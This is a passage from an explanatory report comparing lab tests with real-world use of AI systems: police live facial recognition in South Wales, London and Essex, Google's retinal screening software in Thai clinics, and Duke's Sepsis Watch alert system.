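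All of these faults carry over into an audit based on logs. A careful auditor would notice the blank entries and recommend better record-keeping, which would be worth doing. But before the force added the outcome column, even a complete logbook would have listed the seven mistaken stops as correct matches, so the human check would have appeared to work.

Like the Met, the force had a "blue" watchlist of its own officers for measuring missed faces, but the plan failed because operators didn't keep up with the logging. At the Champions League they recorded no decision for 157 of the 367 blue alerts. In March 2018 the researchers instead added photographs of seven of their own volunteers to the watchlist and had them walk past the cameras more than 90 times. The volunteers strolled, jogged, looked at their phones, and wore hats, scarves, glasses or false moustaches.

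The software recognised the volunteers on 76% of the walks. Davies and colleagues also give a figure of 81%, which excludes slow walks straight towards the camera, where the software missed unexpectedly many people. They couldn't explain those misses, but that isn't a good reason to exclude them, so 76% is the better figure. One volunteer had been blinking and trying not to laugh in his photograph, and the software missed him half the time. The researchers lacked the money to test the effects of ethnicity or low light, and the exercise gave no estimate of how often the software would flag the wrong person.

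### In the vans

Some failures were not recorded. When the crowd left the stadium during the Scotland match deployment in February 2018, the software stopped detecting faces for 15 to 20 minutes, although it was still running. It could use only one of the laptop's four processors and had probably overloaded it. Anyone reading the output file later would see a period without alerts and might conclude that nobody on the watchlist had walked past.

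The system had performed worse at the Champions League, where a researcher timed a delay of 90 seconds between the software finding a match and the operator receiving the alert. By then, the person could have been several streets away. To reduce the load on the system, the force cut the maximum number of faces the software could analyse from 300 a second to 50, and NEC eventually recommended 20. Neither algorithm worked after dark, although many of the rugby matches and concerts were on autumn and winter evenings.

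Many of the false alerts at the Champions League came from a small number of bad photographs. The force had collected images from several European police forces, surveillance and social media, and in some of them people were squinting, smiling or tilting their heads. Fifteen people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all the alerts, and 13 of them had photographs taken outside a police station. The force later changed how it photographed everyone in custody, which it had not expected to do when it bought the software.

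Other problems were specific to one day. On 31 May 2017 a street seller set up a stall near one of the vans, and a large Italian flag kept blowing in front of the camera. The operators discussed having the seller moved on. Then they noticed that people tended to look up as they approached the stall, which gave the camera a better view of their faces.

The operators and their managers also kept changing the threshold. They began with NEC's recommended 0.55, which sent the vans a large number of false alerts, then tried 0.60, which produced very few. They lowered it to 0.57 and later raised it to 0.59, for reasons the researchers never learned. One van at the match against Italy still seems to have been using 0.55, which a laboratory test of the software could not have revealed.

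Trainers told operators to ignore the similarity score and compare the faces, but the researchers often heard operators read high scores aloud, and the scores seemed to affect their decisions. Many people who joined after the Champions League had no formal training, only brief instructions from a colleague. The officers who were supposed to make the stops outside the vans sometimes left for other jobs or, in bad weather, sat inside.

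Of the 31 operators who answered the survey after the Champions League, 81% rated the experience at least four out of five, and all of them felt confident about using the system again. But during the event, researchers had watched operators grow bored and frustrated with the stream of false alerts. People may well enjoy taking part in something new and still find much of the work tedious, but an evaluator with only the survey would have missed the tedium.

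### "Assisted" facial recognition

Davies and colleagues proposed replacing "automated" with "assisted" because, in the vans in Cardiff, they saw the software suggest a match and an operator decide whether to act. For the team working on old crime-scene images, the software ranked up to 200 possible suspects and a member of staff chose among them. At a passport gate, by contrast, the software can largely decide on its own whether a face matches a document.

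The name is accurate about who made the final decision, but it could make the human check sound stronger than it was. Fussey and colleagues point out that a higher threshold moves more of the decision to the software, because operators never see the faces that score below it. Operators also leave more of the decision to the software when they let a high score sway them.

### Comparing the two studies

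The London and Cardiff teams worked separately and compared their results only after collecting most of their data. Their joint paper, published in 2020, describes many of the same problems in both places. Operators in both cities sometimes deferred to the scores. They were also bored, because Cardiff's early deployments produced too many alerts and London's produced hardly any. Close-up images of faces left out details that officers on the street needed. In Cardiff, a flagged man seemed to vanish from the main shopping street because the image didn't show that he was riding a bicycle.

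South Wales differed from London in that operators who disagreed about an alert sometimes let the person go. London's "presumption to intervene" was therefore not an inevitable result of using the software, and a force might be able to change it through training or leadership.

The agreement between the studies makes it less likely that either team just saw what it expected. It is somewhat weaker evidence than two independent replications would be, because both forces used NEC software and the authors chose the shared themes together over several months of discussion. Their London table lists 43 alerts, nine of them confirmed as correct, while the 2019 study counted 42 alerts, with eight confirmed. The extra alert, from the first Romford deployment, is probably the repeat alert for a boy whom officers had already stopped. The authors don't explain it, and they use the figure of 42 elsewhere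 in the paper.

### The regulator's audit in 2025

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had scanned, took South Wales Police to court and won on appeal in August 2020. Biometric Update's *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful* reports that the judges found no clear guidance on where police could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. They also found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or gender bias. Davies and colleagues had called for clear watchlist criteria two years earlier. The force announced in April 2023 that it would bring back the cameras, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023).

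The ICO had supported Bridges in court. Its *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) summarises its own audit, which was much more favourable to the police. The forces agreed to the audit and its scope, which covered live facial recognition in South Wales and searches of stored images by both forces. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. They gave both uses a "high" assurance rating and made six recommendations for the live one. The improvements they highlighted for live use concerned how long the force keeps data and how it reviews and numbers versions of its policies.

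The auditors examined several matters that had concerned the Cardiff researchers. They checked that staff had training, that the force assessed whether each deployment was necessary, and that it told the public about the cameras. The researchers had also found that poor images caused false alerts. The auditors' published finding on images was that the force could show it had obtained them lawfully, but a lawfully obtained image can still cause false alerts if its quality is poor.

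The audit's agreed scope included accuracy, but the published summary contains no error rates and no information on how often operators accept a wrong match or whether the software still stalls in a crowd. The listed methods do not include attending a live deployment. The auditors may have covered some of this in the full report, which the ICO did not publish. They warned that their ratings might not be a comprehensive assessment.

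In Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*, a chief superintendent says that the force has had no false alerts "for several years". The software has improved a great deal, so this may be close to the truth. But the claim depends on what the force treats as a false alert, as with the Met's count in Croydon. Under the definition the force used in 2018, if operators had accepted every alert, none would have counted as false.

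The auditors did observe a pilot in which officers used a phone app to scan the faces of people they had stopped or wanted to identify. Because the pilot was new, they gave the forces feedback instead of formal recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on figures that Big Brother Watch later obtained through a freedom of information request. In 2025, officers in South Wales scanned 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with 11% of those arrested in the area and about 7% of its population. The force said the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach. The totals don't show why officers chose those people, and no independent observer seems to have published an account of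 how officers decide whom to scan.

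## Essex Police, 2024 to 2026: one system, three kinds of check

No outsider seems to have studied officers at work in Essex as the Cardiff researchers did in South Wales, but three bodies examined Essex Police's live facial recognition in different ways. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that the software recognised 89% of the people it was meant to find in recorded footage. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that University of Cambridge criminologists sent actors past the force's own cameras and measured a recognition rate of 50.7% at the same threshold. The ICO audited how the force handled personal data and gave it a fairly good rating.

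### Evidence from the supplier

Essex Police began using the cameras in August 2024. The force's algorithm came from Corsight, an Israeli company, so the tests of NEC's software for the Met and South Wales Police did not apply to it. The force asked its supplier for independent evidence on bias and received American results from 2022. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, sets out those results.

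In one of these tests, the rate at which the software wrongly matched two different people ranged from 0.0005 for white women to 0.0011 for black women. The force and Corsight presented the difference, a "bias differential" of 0.0006, as the lowest of any algorithm tested. The difference is small because both rates are small, but the rate for black women was more than twice that for white women. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* adds that the American institute that ran the test held no information to support Corsight's figures. In the other test, by the US Department of Homeland Security, the software identified 99.8% of people.

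An earlier version of the assessment committed the force to a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that false alerts would fall equally on different groups. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's software. Similarity scores have no common scale, so 0.6 from one algorithm may be much stricter than 0.6 from another. The force set its cameras to 0.55 instead. Its own acceptance test in July 2024, with police officers as the subjects, had produced no false alerts even at 0.45.

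### How each check worked

The laboratory reused footage from its 2022 test of NEC's software, filmed on five bright, sunny days during four deployments in London and one in Cardiff. The 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, usually walked past the cameras ten times each. The testers photographed them in even light against a plain background and asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras.

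The testers then ran Corsight's software over the recordings with the volunteers' photographs added to about 180,000 custody images. A watchlist that long produces enough false alerts to count, and they scaled the result down to more realistic list lengths. At a threshold of 0.55, they counted seven false alerts, all involving three volunteers. For a list of 1,800 people, they estimated one false alert for every 57,000 people passing.

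The Cambridge researchers, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, tested Essex's system on the street. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe 188 actors walking past marked police vans during a real deployment in Chelmsford. As in Berlin, the researchers could count the people the software missed. They tested the cameras and software, but not how officers judged alerts. The laboratory's evaluation also left out operators' judgement.

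The ICO's auditors gave the force "reasonable" assurance on data protection for live facial recognition, one grade below the "high" they gave it for searches of stored images. They came after the last deployment, so they could not watch a live operation.

| | ICO audit | Laboratory test | Cambridge field experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | Report in 2026, footage from summer 2022 | February 2025 |
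| Subject | The force's data protection | Corsight's algorithm, on footage from London and Cardiff | Essex's own cameras and software |
| Scale | One police force | 401 volunteers, 3,988 walks | 188 actors, 2,251 observations |
| People on the watchlist found at 0.55 | Not measured | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Difference between black and white participants | Not measured | 3.2 points, not significant | About 10 points, significant |
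| How officers judged alerts | No deployment to watch | Excluded | Not studied |

### 89 people or 51

If 100 wanted people walked past the cameras, the software would flag 89 of them based on the laboratory's result, or about 51 based on the Cambridge result. The force recorded 350 correct alerts before the pause in August 2025. Over the same period, the software would have missed about 40 more people on the watchlists at the laboratory's rate, or about 340 at the Cambridge rate.

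Chance can't explain a gap this large. Even if we count each actor only once and assume only half were on the watchlist, the Cambridge figure would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The laboratory's margin is about two points. Both studies used the same threshold, and the software still found 83% of people in the laboratory's footage at a threshold of 0.63. The choice of statistical test doesn't matter either, because both figures are simple averages.

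Light and location are more promising explanations. The laboratory's rate varied from 84% to 93% between days and places, more than chance would explain, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* reports that environmental conditions had an effect in both studies. This is the only explanation that both studies directly support. But all the laboratory's footage came from sunny days in July and August, so we can't use it to estimate how many people the software would miss in February.

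The cameras also differed. The laboratory tested Corsight's algorithm on footage from other forces' deployments, so a poorly placed camera in Essex could not have affected its result. After the August 2025 pause, Essex Police changed its settings so the software would wait for a larger, clearer image of a face before looking for a match. This suggests small images had been a problem, though the force made the change to reduce false alerts, not to catch more people.

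The effect of the photographs is harder to assess. The laboratory used pictures taken on the same day as the walks, while a real watchlist contains older and worse ones. If the Cambridge researchers also used fresh pictures of their actors, photographs would not explain the difference between the studies, but 89% would still be too high an estimate for ordinary police work.

The two teams may also have tested different versions of the software. The laboratory tested a version called Apollo 4, but Jennings doesn't say which version the Cambridge experiment used. Corsight says it has changed the algorithm since the Cambridge results, so neither figure necessarily describes the software now in the vans.

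A small exercise by the force somewhat supports the lower figure. In October 2024, at Southend, the software issued five alerts, one of which led officers to the wrong person. The force later replayed the footage with the threshold lowered to 0.40, and the software flagged four more people. Staff compared the images and thought all four appeared to be on the watchlist, but couldn't be certain. If they were right, the live system had caught four wanted people and missed at least four. On the laboratory's footage, the same change raised the recognition rate only from 89% to 95%.

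Although one afternoon in Southend proves little, the Cambridge figure is a better guide than the laboratory's to what the Essex vans could do in early 2025, because it came from the vans. The laboratory's figure is more useful for judging the algorithm when the light and photographs are good.

### Did the software recognise black people more easily?

Both studies found that the software correctly flagged black people more often than white people. The Cambridge researchers found that if 100 black and 100 white people on the watchlist passed the cameras, it would correctly flag about ten more of the black people. In the laboratory's test, the rates were 90.8% for black volunteers and 87.6% for white ones. The laboratory called this difference not statistically significant, which means that chance could plausibly have produced it, not that the groups were equal. Judging by the laboratory's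 standard errors, the true gap could be anything from about one percentage point higher for white people to seven points higher for black people.

The gap was wider among men, at 94.3% for black men and 86.5% for white men. The laboratory's test of all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together was also not significant. Comparing black and white men directly, using the laboratory's figures, gives a gap about three times its standard error, which would normally count as significant. However, these were the two most extreme of the six groups, and picking out extremes afterwards tends to exaggerate a difference. More black volunteers also attended on 28 July, the day with the highest recognition rate, which may have widened the gap.

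A difference between groups is also easier to see when the software misses many people. At a recognition rate near 89%, most faces score well above the threshold, so slightly higher scores for one group change few results. They change more results at a rate near 50%, because many faces then score close to the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, the shift that produces a 3.2-point gap at the laboratory's recognition rate would produce a gap of about seven points at the Cambridge rate. The two studies' findings on ethnicity are therefore closer than their verdicts suggest.

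The Cambridge analysis would have made the difference look more certain than it was if it treated every walk as a separate person. The actors walked past repeatedly, and someone the software recognises once is likely to be recognised again. Jennings doesn't report how the researchers handled this. The laboratory avoided the problem by calculating a rate for each volunteer before comparing the groups.

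False matches were rare in the Cambridge experiment, but four of the six involved black participants, who made up 23.8% of the observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers calling the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive". If the six matches were independent, an imbalance at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. They may not have been independent, since one person's face can trigger several false alerts, as happened in the laboratory's test.

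### The pause and the advice

The force has given two explanations for stopping, and both may be true. Jennings writes that it paused on 26 August 2025 after three false alerts in nine days. The first came from a tiny image file, though Corsight had reconfigured the system to reject such files after the Southend mistake. The second scored 55.19 on the force's 100-point scale, just above the threshold. The third involved a side-on photograph of a missing child. That file was large and the match scored 75.46, so none of the thresholds under discussion would have prevented the alert. Elsewhere, the force says that it paused because of the Cambridge results, a reason Jennings' assessment also mentions.

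The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the ICO published its audit. The auditors recorded that the force had identified possible accuracy and bias risks, and said it must reduce them before using the cameras again. They had not found these risks through measurements of their own. The Cambridge report came out the same month, more than a year after the fieldwork.

By then, a local data ethics committee had told the force not to favour one study over the other. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, whose office had helped to commission the laboratory's test, had advised against setting the threshold below 0.50 or above 0.55. He said the force could lower it to 0.51, but that 1.7% more identifications might not be worth 0.23% more false alarms.

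Both percentages seem to come from the laboratory's test with 180,000 images on the watchlist. With the Essex lists, which average about 2,000, the extra false alarms would be roughly one for every 39,000 people passing. The gain in identifications could be larger than 1.7% if, as in Chelmsford, the software was missing half the people it should have found. The Cambridge researchers recommended a lower threshold, and by the laboratory's criteria the software was still fair across groups at a threshold of 0.50 with a list of 1,800.

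There is still a good argument for caution, because a false alert can send officers to someone who has done nothing, while a missed identification lets a wanted person walk on. The force kept its threshold at 0.55, and in the laboratory's test the extra false alerts at lower thresholds mainly affected black women.

Essex Police also reviewed the records of its past deployments and found no sign of a disparity between groups after an alert. This is a reasonable check on how officers treat the people the software flags, but it can't address the Cambridge finding, which was about people the software fails to flag. The force now reviews its "positive interventions" every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity, and that review has the same limitation.

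The ICO has recommended that all forces test routinely for bias, including bias arising from who is on the watchlist. Essex Police doesn't normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, which makes such testing difficult. The ICO's August 2026 report covered police forces more widely, and its audits of five forces produced the 107 recommendations described at the start.

### Results since the restart

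Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*, which draws partly on a company announcement, gives totals for the first 22 deployments. The software scanned 353,000 faces and issued 173 alerts, and officers intervened 143 times and made 57 arrests. Your Thurrock's *Essex Police make 38 Live Facial Recognition arrests in May* (2026) reports the force's figure of 162 arrests since August 2024.

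The force recorded no false matches in 353,000 faces, whereas the laboratory's estimated rate implies about seven. The difference was larger before the pause, when the force recorded four false alerts in nearly 2.6 million faces, compared with about 50 at the laboratory's rate. The laboratory's estimate rests on only three people's faces, so it could easily be too high. The force's total may also include people whom the cameras scanned more than once. As with Croydon's count, operators may have dismissed some bad matches without logging them, which an observer in the van could check.

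The force's own publications are not always reliable. On its website, Essex Police says it scanned 108,000 faces before the pause, and equates one false alert in 57,000 with "less than 0.2%", when the rate is about 0.002%. It also attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images, which seems a poor fit for the large photograph of the missing child.

### Has anyone watched the operators?

The website also has results for 16 recent deployments, with a total of 145 alerts, none listed as incorrect, and 118 "positive interventions". For one deployment, the force lists 15 alerts, none incorrect, but one incorrect intervention. The table doesn't include an explanation, but officers may have received a correct alert and stopped the wrong person in the crowd.

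It also doesn't explain what happened after the other alerts. The force's definition of a false alert includes any match that an operator rejects as the wrong person, so if staff applied it consistently, they rejected none of the 145. London's officers had rejected 16 of 42. The software may now be so accurate that operators have almost nothing to reject, or operators may be accepting whatever appears on the screen. The records would look the same in both cases as long as the matches were correct, but operators who accept every match wouldn't catch a mistake by the software.

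The Cambridge team's second study used records to examine what followed from alerts. Woodward's *Police tweak 'biased' facial recognition software* reports that it covered more than 40 deployments up to February 2025, with 123 interventions, 48 arrests and one confirmed mistaken intervention. According to Big Brother Watch, Cambridge researchers also found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments.

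Researchers on a University of Essex criminology project got closer to the vans, doing fieldwork at several deployments in July and August 2025, just before the pause. They collected 115 survey responses from the public and 20 from local businesses, and did 11 follow-up interviews. These were about trust, privacy and support for the technology. The force also invites members of the public to visit the vans and see the software working, but a short visit on the force's terms is unlikely to show how an operator behaves late in a dull shift.

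Fussey is the obvious person to study the operators, and the force has arranged for him to do an independent academic review. Jennings' assessment, which names Murray alongside Fussey, still lists the date as "to be agreed", and no findings seem to have appeared. The review is supposed to cover ethics, human rights and governance, and to include advice on policy, practice and deployments. If Fussey does watch the officers at work, he may be assessing procedures he helped write.

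## Eye screening in Thai clinics

The researchers who watched nurses use Google's eye-screening software in Thailand seem to have had a much larger conflict of interest than Fussey's possible one in Essex. Google had developed the software and employed six of the study's seven authors, according to Experientia's *Google Health’s human-centred observational study on AI’s real-world problems*. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) still reported a mismatch between the image quality the software required and the photographs nurses could take in ordinary clinics.

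Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, but doctors can often preserve sight if they find it early. Thailand's health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013 and aimed to check at least 60% of people with diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that the programme reached fewer than half each year, partly because it lacked trained people to read retinal photographs. The country had 1,500 ophthalmologists, 200 of them retinal specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Half of these doctors worked in Bangkok, while most patients lived 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually practise.

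### How nurses worked before the software

In the Thai programme, a nurse or technician takes a single 45-degree photograph of the back of each eye, without drops to widen the pupil (Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues, *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, 2020). The nurses Beede and colleagues met looked at the images before a doctor did. Most felt able to spot the disease but not to judge how serious it was. They emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically got answers one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message and got answers within days, or occasionally hours.

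Google's software grades the severity of the disease and, in principle, returns a result in under ten minutes. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, compares this with a wait of up to ten weeks under the old system. The comparison is fair for patients whose images waited in a batch. It exaggerates the benefit for patients the nurse was already worried about, because many of them got a faster answer through instant messaging, which was used as a workaround. The software could save the most time for patients whose disease the nurse had missed.

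Some nurses also hoped to learn from the software's grades. Several complained that doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us," one said) and wanted to use the software's grades to support them.

### Accuracy on stored images

Before the live trial's results came out, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the software on stored photographs of 7,517 patients from the national programme. It detected 97% of the images showing moderate or worse disease, compared with 73% for the programme's human graders. It correctly cleared 96% of the other images, compared with 98% for the graders.

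These figures somewhat overstate the performance of both the software and the graders. A panel of retinal specialists mainly reviewed images on which the software and the grader disagreed. When the two agreed, the researchers generally took their shared answer as correct. After checking a sample of these cases, the researchers estimated that a full review would have put detection at 86% for the software and 61% for the graders. They also excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the grader, the software or both had marked them as too poor to grade. They warned that this might have inflated the software's results.

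According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, the software had since 2018 held a CE mark, which allows a medical device to be sold in Europe. The MIT Technology Review article notes that European and American approval rules focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require developers to show that patients did better.

### Eight months in 11 clinics

Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that the team regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. The researchers watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about what they expected from the software and, later, how it had worked. The patients had agreed to take part, unlike the people police scanned in London and Cardiff.

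The first difficulty was getting a usable photograph. Without drops, the pupil needs darkness to widen, and a busy clinic may have nowhere dark to put the camera. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39% for the Thai trial. In the test on stored images, 15% had also been unusable, which gave some warning of the problem. But that test could not predict the rate in a particular room, and the testers could drop bad images from their calculations.

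Patients who were automatically referred to an ophthalmologist under the trial's original rules had to go to another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

Referring every patient whose image the software rejects can send many healthy people to specialists. If the software rejects a share *u* of images and correctly clears a share *s* of the healthy eyes it grades, the share of healthy people referred is *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*). In the test on stored images, the researchers left out the rejected images, so *u* was zero. The value of *s* was 0.96, which gives 4%. If the software rejects a fifth of images and is otherwise just as accurate, the share rises to 23%. This calculation assumes that each patient has one image and that the software rejects images of healthy and diseased eyes equally often.

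Rejections frustrated the nurses, especially when they thought an image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing photographs. Their frustration doesn't prove that the software was wrong, because a photograph of a healthy eye can be too blurred to grade. The stored images are better evidence of the software's accuracy on this point than the interviews are. In the 2019 test, specialists reviewed a sample of images that either the software or the human grader, but not both, had called ungradable. They agreed with the software on 71% of the images and judged it wrong on the rest.

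Poor internet connections at several clinics caused the next delay, because nurses had to upload each image for processing on remote computers. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* adds that network problems led to some rescheduled appointments. Tests on stored images don't capture these delays, because no patients are waiting and a correct grade counts as correct however long it takes to arrive.

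Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because the time, travel and expense of an immediate referral could cause hardship. This would have been very hard to discover without talking to the nurses, since neither a collection of stored images nor the live system's log would include patients who were never photographed. The nurses' advice may also have affected the accuracy study running alongside the observation, if it kept out people who lived far from a hospital.

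When the software worked well, nurses could identify a positive result immediately and refer the patient sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Beede also said that patients did not much mind whether a human or a computer read their images.

### Observers employed by the developer

Google's researchers could get the trial changed while it was still running. In response to their observations, the team amended the protocol so that eye specialists looked at ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. An outsider could have recommended this but might have had to wait for a final report. The change was good for patients, but the later results come from a trial that the observers had helped to improve, as in Cardiff, so a clinic that simply installed the software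 might do worse.

The unfavourable findings are more credible because publishing them exposed the tool to criticism. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* told a wide audience that even very accurate AI can make things worse. *A "Do No Harm" Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* (2023) later used the trial as a "no-go" case, meaning that the developer had not shown the product was safe for patients before launch. It also asserted that the tool had reduced the quality of care. That assertion goes too far, because interviews and observation at 11 clinics could not establish whether care had become worse overall. The old system had long waits, and its graders missed a good deal of disease.

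One candid paper does not show how many unfavourable studies Google has left unpublished, or that the company would have let its staff publish more damaging evidence, such as patients going blind after the software had cleared them. Most of the problems that Beede and colleagues reported could be fixed with better rooms, better internet connections, or changes to the software and referral rules, and their recommendations were about how to develop and introduce the system. An independent observer might also have asked whether the health ministry should spend its money on training more graders instead.

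Google's public account was milder than the research paper. Beede's post on the company's blog discusses lighting, ungradable images and unnecessary travel, but leaves out the slow connections and the nurses who discouraged patients from taking part.

Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, the study's only author from outside Google, also had a stake in the outcome. He worked at Rajavithi Hospital, which is under the health ministry (The Nation, *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening*), and was the lead author of both the 2019 accuracy test and the live test.

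### Accuracy in live use

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) seems to report the accuracy study that Beede's team worked alongside, although it covers nine sites, not 11. Google and Rajavithi Hospital paid for it. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the software graded patients' images on the spot, and regional retinal specialists checked every image as a safety measure. A separate panel of specialists supplied the reference grades.

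The study measured how well the software detected vision-threatening disease, meaning retinopathy that was at least severe, or swelling at the centre of the retina. The 2019 paper also gives figures for this narrower category, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable.

| | Stored images (2019) | Live use (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7,517 | 7,651 |
| Diseased cases the software detected | 93.6% | 91.4% |
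| Healthy cases the software cleared | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| Human readers | The programme's regional graders | Retinal specialists |
| Diseased cases the human readers detected | 63.5% | 84.8% |
| Healthy cases the human readers cleared | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The software's accuracy held up well in live use. Its detection rate there has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the rate may not have fallen. The software also detected significantly more disease than the specialists did. About four in five of the people it flagged had vision-threatening disease.

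These results don't contradict the observers, because software can grade eyes as well as a specialist and still reject a fifth of the images or keep patients waiting while a photograph uploads. The study also reports that 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, received a referral, but that total combines patients with signs of disease, those with poor eyesight and those whose images the software could not grade.

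In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accepted the accuracy results but called the benefits to care "implied but unproven". They wanted evidence that instant results made patients more likely to attend their referrals and that the software saved staff time. They also pointed out that the trial's second readers were retinal specialists, unlike the national programme's usual graders. Even a correctly referred patient might find no specialist available.

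### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Randomised trials of AI screening elsewhere partly answer Yuan and Lee's question. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they received an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grade. In a trial with young people with diabetes, all of those offered AI screening during a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, while only 22% of those given an ordinary referral did. Observation could have suggested why people attend or stay away, but measuring the difference required a comparison group.

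Independent testing has also grown. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 evaluation of eight commercial systems on images from more than 200,000 routine screening visits in north-east London. The systems detected 83.7% to 98.7% of cases that needed referral, and wrongly flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of visits by people with no visible disease. The researchers were independent, unlike Beede's team, but they worked from stored images, so they could not have seen what happened in the clinic, such as a nurse turning a patient away.

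Few national eye-screening programmes rely on AI yet. Singapore uses an AI system to sort images before humans grade them, and Scotland adopted an older form of automated sorting in 2011. Three systems have clearance in the United States. Retinal Physician warns that screening more people is of limited use if the health service cannot treat the disease that screening finds.

Google has moved from trials to licensing. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* (2024) names three partners in India and Thailand that would seek local approval and aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. Wang (2025), Google's country director for Thailand, announced in a Thai-language post that about one million of the screenings would take place in Thailand. Spread evenly over the decade, these would cover roughly 2% of the country's 4.5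 million people with diabetes each year.

*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the software had supported more than one million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. It also reports that patients can now receive a diagnosis in as little as two minutes, but it does not give the usual wait or the share of images that the software rejects.

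## Sepsis alerts and scan-reading tools in working hospitals

In the Thai clinics, nurses could give the software's result to the patient in front of them. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses used an AI system called Sepsis Watch to monitor patients they couldn't see, and had to persuade a doctor elsewhere in the building to act on its alerts.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection in which the body damages its own tissues and organs, often within hours. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that about 1.7 million American adults go into hospital with it each year, and links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in deaths. Treatment is usually straightforward and starts with antibiotics. Diagnosis is harder, because no single test confirms sepsis and blood cultures take a day or two. A clinician told the anthropologist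 Madeleine Clare Elish, for her paper *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), that diagnosis often came down to "gut instinct".

Hospitals want software that detects signs of sepsis in a patient's record before the staff do. Duke had already tried a simpler system that warned when patients were getting worse, and nurses dismissed 63.4% of its alerts.

### From the model to the bedside

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke's own team built Sepsis Watch for the emergency department. Every five minutes, the software pulls new data from the hospital's records and checks whether each patient meets the hospital's definition of sepsis. Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates each patient's risk of meeting it within the next four hours.

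The results appear as coloured cards on a tablet used by a nurse on the rapid response team, which looks after deteriorating patients across the hospital. A black card means the patient meets the definition of sepsis, and a red one means high risk. For every black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor decides to treat for sepsis, the nurse follows the patient on a separate list and checks that staff complete the "bundle", a set of tests and treatments due within three and six hours.

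The team ran the model silently for three months before the launch in November 2018. They set the threshold so that one nurse would get at most four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, about 14 patients met the definition of sepsis and another seven were at high risk.

Duke's clinical leaders wanted as many alerts as possible to be right and accepted a model that couldn't explain its scores. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes and that doctors treat it much the same way whatever the cause. That choice made things difficult for the nurses on the phone, because doctors asked them why the software had flagged a patient.

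### The phone calls

*Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), a report for the New York research institute Data & Society, describes what those nurses did to make the system work. The study lasted two years. Before the launch, Elish spent about 20 hours interviewing technologists, clinicians and administrators and about 15 hours observing on the wards. The 2020 Wired article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that she spent days shadowing and interviewing nurses and emergency doctors.

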